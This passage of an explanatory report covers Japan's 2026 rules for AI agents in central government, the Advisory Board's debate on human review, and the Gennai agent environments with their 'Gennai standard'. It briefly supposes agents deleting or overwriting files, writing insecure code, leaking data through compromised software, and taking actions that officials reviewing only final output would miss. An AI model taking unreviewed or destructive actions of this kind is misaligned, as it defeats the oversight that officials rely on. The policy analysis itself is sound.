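The secretariat also planned a column, for government use only, naming specific evaluation tools and benchmarks. The published checklist omits this column, so outsiders cannot tell whether the column names any tools from J-AISI.

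J-AISI therefore has the most influence on what a ministry might ask a bidder to test or demonstrate, and much less on the rules about who assesses a project and who decides.

### When the revised rules took effect

The inter-ministry board introduced the revision in stages. CAIOs had until 30 June 2026 to put the required measures in place, including rules for staff and procedures for AI failures. On 1 July the arrangements for reporting and advice expanded to cover systems such as video generators and AI agents, for which the guideline sets no detailed requirements. The rest of the revision, including the new checklist, took effect on 1 September. The detailed requirements then also covered voice input and the generation of images and speech.

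## AI agents and the Gennai system, July to December 2026

The inter-ministry board defined the AI agents that came under central oversight on 1 July 2026 as AI systems that sense their environment and act autonomously to achieve a particular goal. It took this definition from the AI Guidelines for Business. If someone asks a ministry for documents, a chatbot might draft an email in reply, while an agent could also find the documents, save copies and send the email.

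The definition includes systems with only limited autonomy, so a good deal of new office software could count as an agent.

### Which rules apply to agents

The board set almost no specific measures for agents, citing the current state of their use in government. It applied only the parts of the guideline that cover oversight and serious failures.

| Part of the guideline | Ordinary text system | AI agent |
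|---|---|---|
| Procurement and contract checklists | The planner has to consult them | For reference |
| Testing before release and monitoring afterwards | Required | For reference |
| Digital Agency's consultation desk | Available | Available |
| Report to the Advisory Board if the project is likely to be high-risk | Required | Required |
| Quarterly overview for the Advisory Board | Required | Required |
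| Reports on serious failures | Required | Required |

The "for reference" entries come from a footnote, which advises ministries to consult the guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business when managing the risks of AI that the detailed rules do not cover. A planner buying an agent may therefore use requirements from the procurement checklist but does not have to.

Because the checklist is optional for agents, ministries depend more on advice from the Advisory Board, so J-AISI's membership and its work in the secretariat become more important. Outsiders would find it much harder to trace a comment at a meeting than a citation in a checklist.

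A ministry might, for example, use an agent to check staff travel claims and pay the valid ones. If the agent pays without an official judging its decisions, it is rated as likely to be high-risk under the high-risk test, and the CAIO has to report the project. If an official approves every payment, the rating can be low. The Advisory Board might then see the agent only in a quarterly overview, and the ministry would have neither detailed rules nor an expert assessment unless it asked for advice.

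The test's question about human review also suits agents poorly. An agent can change files or contact outside services before it produces its final output, and an official who reads only that output may not notice these actions.

### Agents that staff build themselves

The guideline has one specific rule on agents, which applies to systems that let officials build their own. The planner responsible for such a system can either restrict staff from building agents that act without anyone judging their output, or require the builder to report such an agent before using it.

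The report goes to the CAIO or to the officials who run the system, who must pass it on to the CAIO. Since a lack of review is enough for a high-risk rating, the CAIO would normally then report the agent to the Advisory Board. The Board, which advises the whole government, could therefore receive a report about a small automation made by one official.

The rule, which took effect on 1 September, requires builders to file a report but not to get permission, and the guideline does not tell them to wait for a reply. The rule relies on builders to recognise that nobody is checking the output. A technical restriction would be more dependable, but it would stop harmless agents, such as one that sorts an official's own notes.

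### The Advisory Board's discussion of agent rules

After its March meeting, the Advisory Board met on 30 April, 14 July and 29 September 2026. As of 24 November, the Digital Agency's *Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* listed no later meetings.

Agents were a main subject in July, according to the summary in the Digital Agency's *The 5th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026). The secretariat said that one topic for the year was whether the government's binding rules could define specific measures for agents. It expected to work out the details through guidance. It would draw on the AI Guidelines for Business and existing work by J-AISI and the OECD, and consider how to apply these in government.

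This is an official statement that the secretariat intends to use J-AISI's work in rules for agents. It is still a plan, and the summary does not name a specific J-AISI document.

Members disagreed more about how closely people should supervise agents than about whether they should. One member wanted limits on what an agent may do and what information it may consult, but warned against asking for too much human confirmation. The secretariat replied that a person can approve an agent's actions, watch and step in when necessary, or stay out of the process altogether, and it thought the choice should depend on the task.

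The chair, Kadobayashi, expected government to favour more human involvement than scientific research does, because people expect government not to make mistakes. Sakuma, a member who presented on companies' use of agents, said some companies now grade systems by autonomy as well as by how people use the output. Others still require so much human involvement that they gain little efficiency.

Unlike the present test, grading by autonomy would let a ministry treat an agent that searches public websites differently from one that sends payments, even if nobody reviews either. A more selective form of human review was also under discussion by October. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) refers to a proposal for the procurement guideline that staff confirm actions that cannot be undone, such as sending money.

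The Advisory Board can only advise on agents it knows about. Sakuma described a survey of about 50 companies in which 64% said they did not fully know what AI they were using. Often, a supplier had added an AI function to existing software through an update. Agents could enter ministries in the same way. The secretariat believed that ministries knew what AI they were using, but agreed that checks for omissions needed to continue. It added that the regular reports focus on information systems, while ministries supervise services on standard terms separately.

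The Ministry of Defense presented examples of its use of AI, including agents, at the same meeting, but the Digital Agency did not publish the slides. The guideline excludes systems that handle sensitive security information, so the presentation is not evidence that the Advisory Board assesses the ministry's most sensitive projects.

### Agents on Gennai

Gennai, the generative AI environment that the Digital Agency built for government staff, has made these questions more pressing. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for more than 100,000 officials to have access from May 2026, according to the agency's March 2026 slides. The trial that began that May covers about 180,000 officials, according to the agency's May slides.

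On 20 October, the agency began adding agents to Gennai and published safety rules called the "Gennai standard" (三村, 2026, *デジタル庁「源内」にAIエージェント機能、政府職員約18万人へ順次展開 ソブリンAIが国家・経済安全保障で重要になる理由*). The standard treats two environments differently, as 春夏冬 explains.

| | Agent Chat (エージェントチャット) | Gennai Workshop (源内工房) |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Carries out several tasks from an instruction in ordinary language and produces a file or document | Browses websites, runs commands and builds working prototypes, in chains of tens to hundreds of steps |
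| Availability | Gradual rollout from 20 October 2026 | Planned for about December 2026 |
| Who may use it | Staff who accept a pop-up notice about precautions | Staff who reach a set level in a literacy check or similar, and whom an administrator has confirmed |
| Examples of risks | An early mistake affects later steps, or the agent deletes or overwrites files | The agent writes insecure code, or compromised outside software leaks information |
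| What users have to do | Back up important files, limit the agent's scope and check the result | Define the purpose, data and outside connections, and run nothing they do not understand |

The stricter entry conditions for Gennai Workshop are sensible because the Workshop gives an agent more freedom. The ban on running anything the user does not understand will be harder to apply. An official without programming experience may understand what a prototype is for but not the hundred steps that produced it. How well the ban works will therefore depend largely on how demanding the literacy check is.

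The agency also plans a library where staff across ministries can share "skills", which are work procedures for agents to follow. This could prevent a lot of duplicated work, but a mistake in a popular skill could spread to many offices. The agency did not give a launch date for the library.

日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026) announced a Digital Agency workshop on 17 November at which 34 officials from 27 organisations were to build prototype AI agents on Gennai. About 20 technical advisers from 11 AI companies were to help them.

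### The main rules of the Gennai standard

The standard's full title translates as "Standard on Governance, Security and Safety for Government AI Gennai". It divides responsibility among three groups:

- users, mainly government staff
- administrators, including each ministry's CAIO and IT managers
- the Digital Agency staff who plan, develop and run Gennai

The inter-ministry board had called for this kind of division in a footnote to the procurement guideline. It noted that responsibility for a system shared by the Digital Agency may be split between the agency and the ministries, and told them to make clear who is responsible for what.

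Under the standard, users should check, correct or stop an agent's work at suitable points, and they remain responsible for the final decision. They must not copy output into official documents without checking it. They should confirm important facts in primary sources such as laws, and check calculations by another method. If a use is likely to be high-risk, they have to set out its purpose, risks and safeguards and report it to the CAIO, which links Gennai to the Advisory Board's process.

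The phrase "suitable points" avoids the excessive confirmation that Advisory Board members worried about, but it leaves room for judgment, so two officials could supervise the same agent very differently.

The standard has stricter rules on information about people. Staff may use AI to search for a person only when their duties require it. They may not use it to infer beliefs that someone has not disclosed, predict a person's future behaviour, or compile a record on someone from several sources. These Gennai rules restrict what staff do, but they do not stop a model from revealing personal data. A ministry would therefore also need the privacy questions in J-AISI's evaluation guide, which test the system itself.

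Administrators monitor use and costs and manage access to the agents. The agency's developers have to keep development and testing separate from the live system, get approval to change that system, and limit permissions to what each task needs. They also have to keep audit records that nobody can alter. These records would help reconstruct what an agent did between an official's instruction and the final result.

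Another principle is to avoid depending on a single AI supplier and to keep Gennai working if a service is cut off. This follows government policy in the AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet revised on 14 July 2026. The plan's passage on Gennai, which the Digital Agency's September slides quote, refers to choosing and running AI safely without relying too heavily on particular companies or models. J-AISI's manual for CAIOs has a similar aim.

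### J-AISI's part in the standard

春夏冬 reports that the Digital Agency said it drew up the Gennai standard with J-AISI's cooperation. This is closer collaboration than the procurement checklist shows, because the agency described the institute as taking part in this work.

The article describes this cooperation without specifying whether J-AISI wrote any of the text, commented on a draft or tested the agents, or whether the standard cites J-AISI's guides. The rules do not settle this, because their warnings about prompt injection and requirements for audit records fit J-AISI's guidance but are also common in general security advice.

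The distinction between commenting and testing matters because the Digital Agency develops Gennai, wrote the standard for it, and provides the secretariat for the board that advises on high-risk uses. An outside test could reveal weaknesses that the agency had missed or was inclined to underestimate. J-AISI is better placed than the agency to run such a test, although it would not be fully independent because it helped with the standard.

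J-AISI is too small to check every agent that staff build. It could do more by testing the two environments, or the skills that many offices share, and by helping the secretariat decide which agent actions need human approval.

Organisations outside central government may also adopt the standard. The Digital Agency plans to release Agent Chat and Gennai Workshop as free, open-source software in about February 2027, so that local governments and companies can run their own versions. The agency has offered them the standard as a model, but they would decide whether to adopt its rules along with the software.
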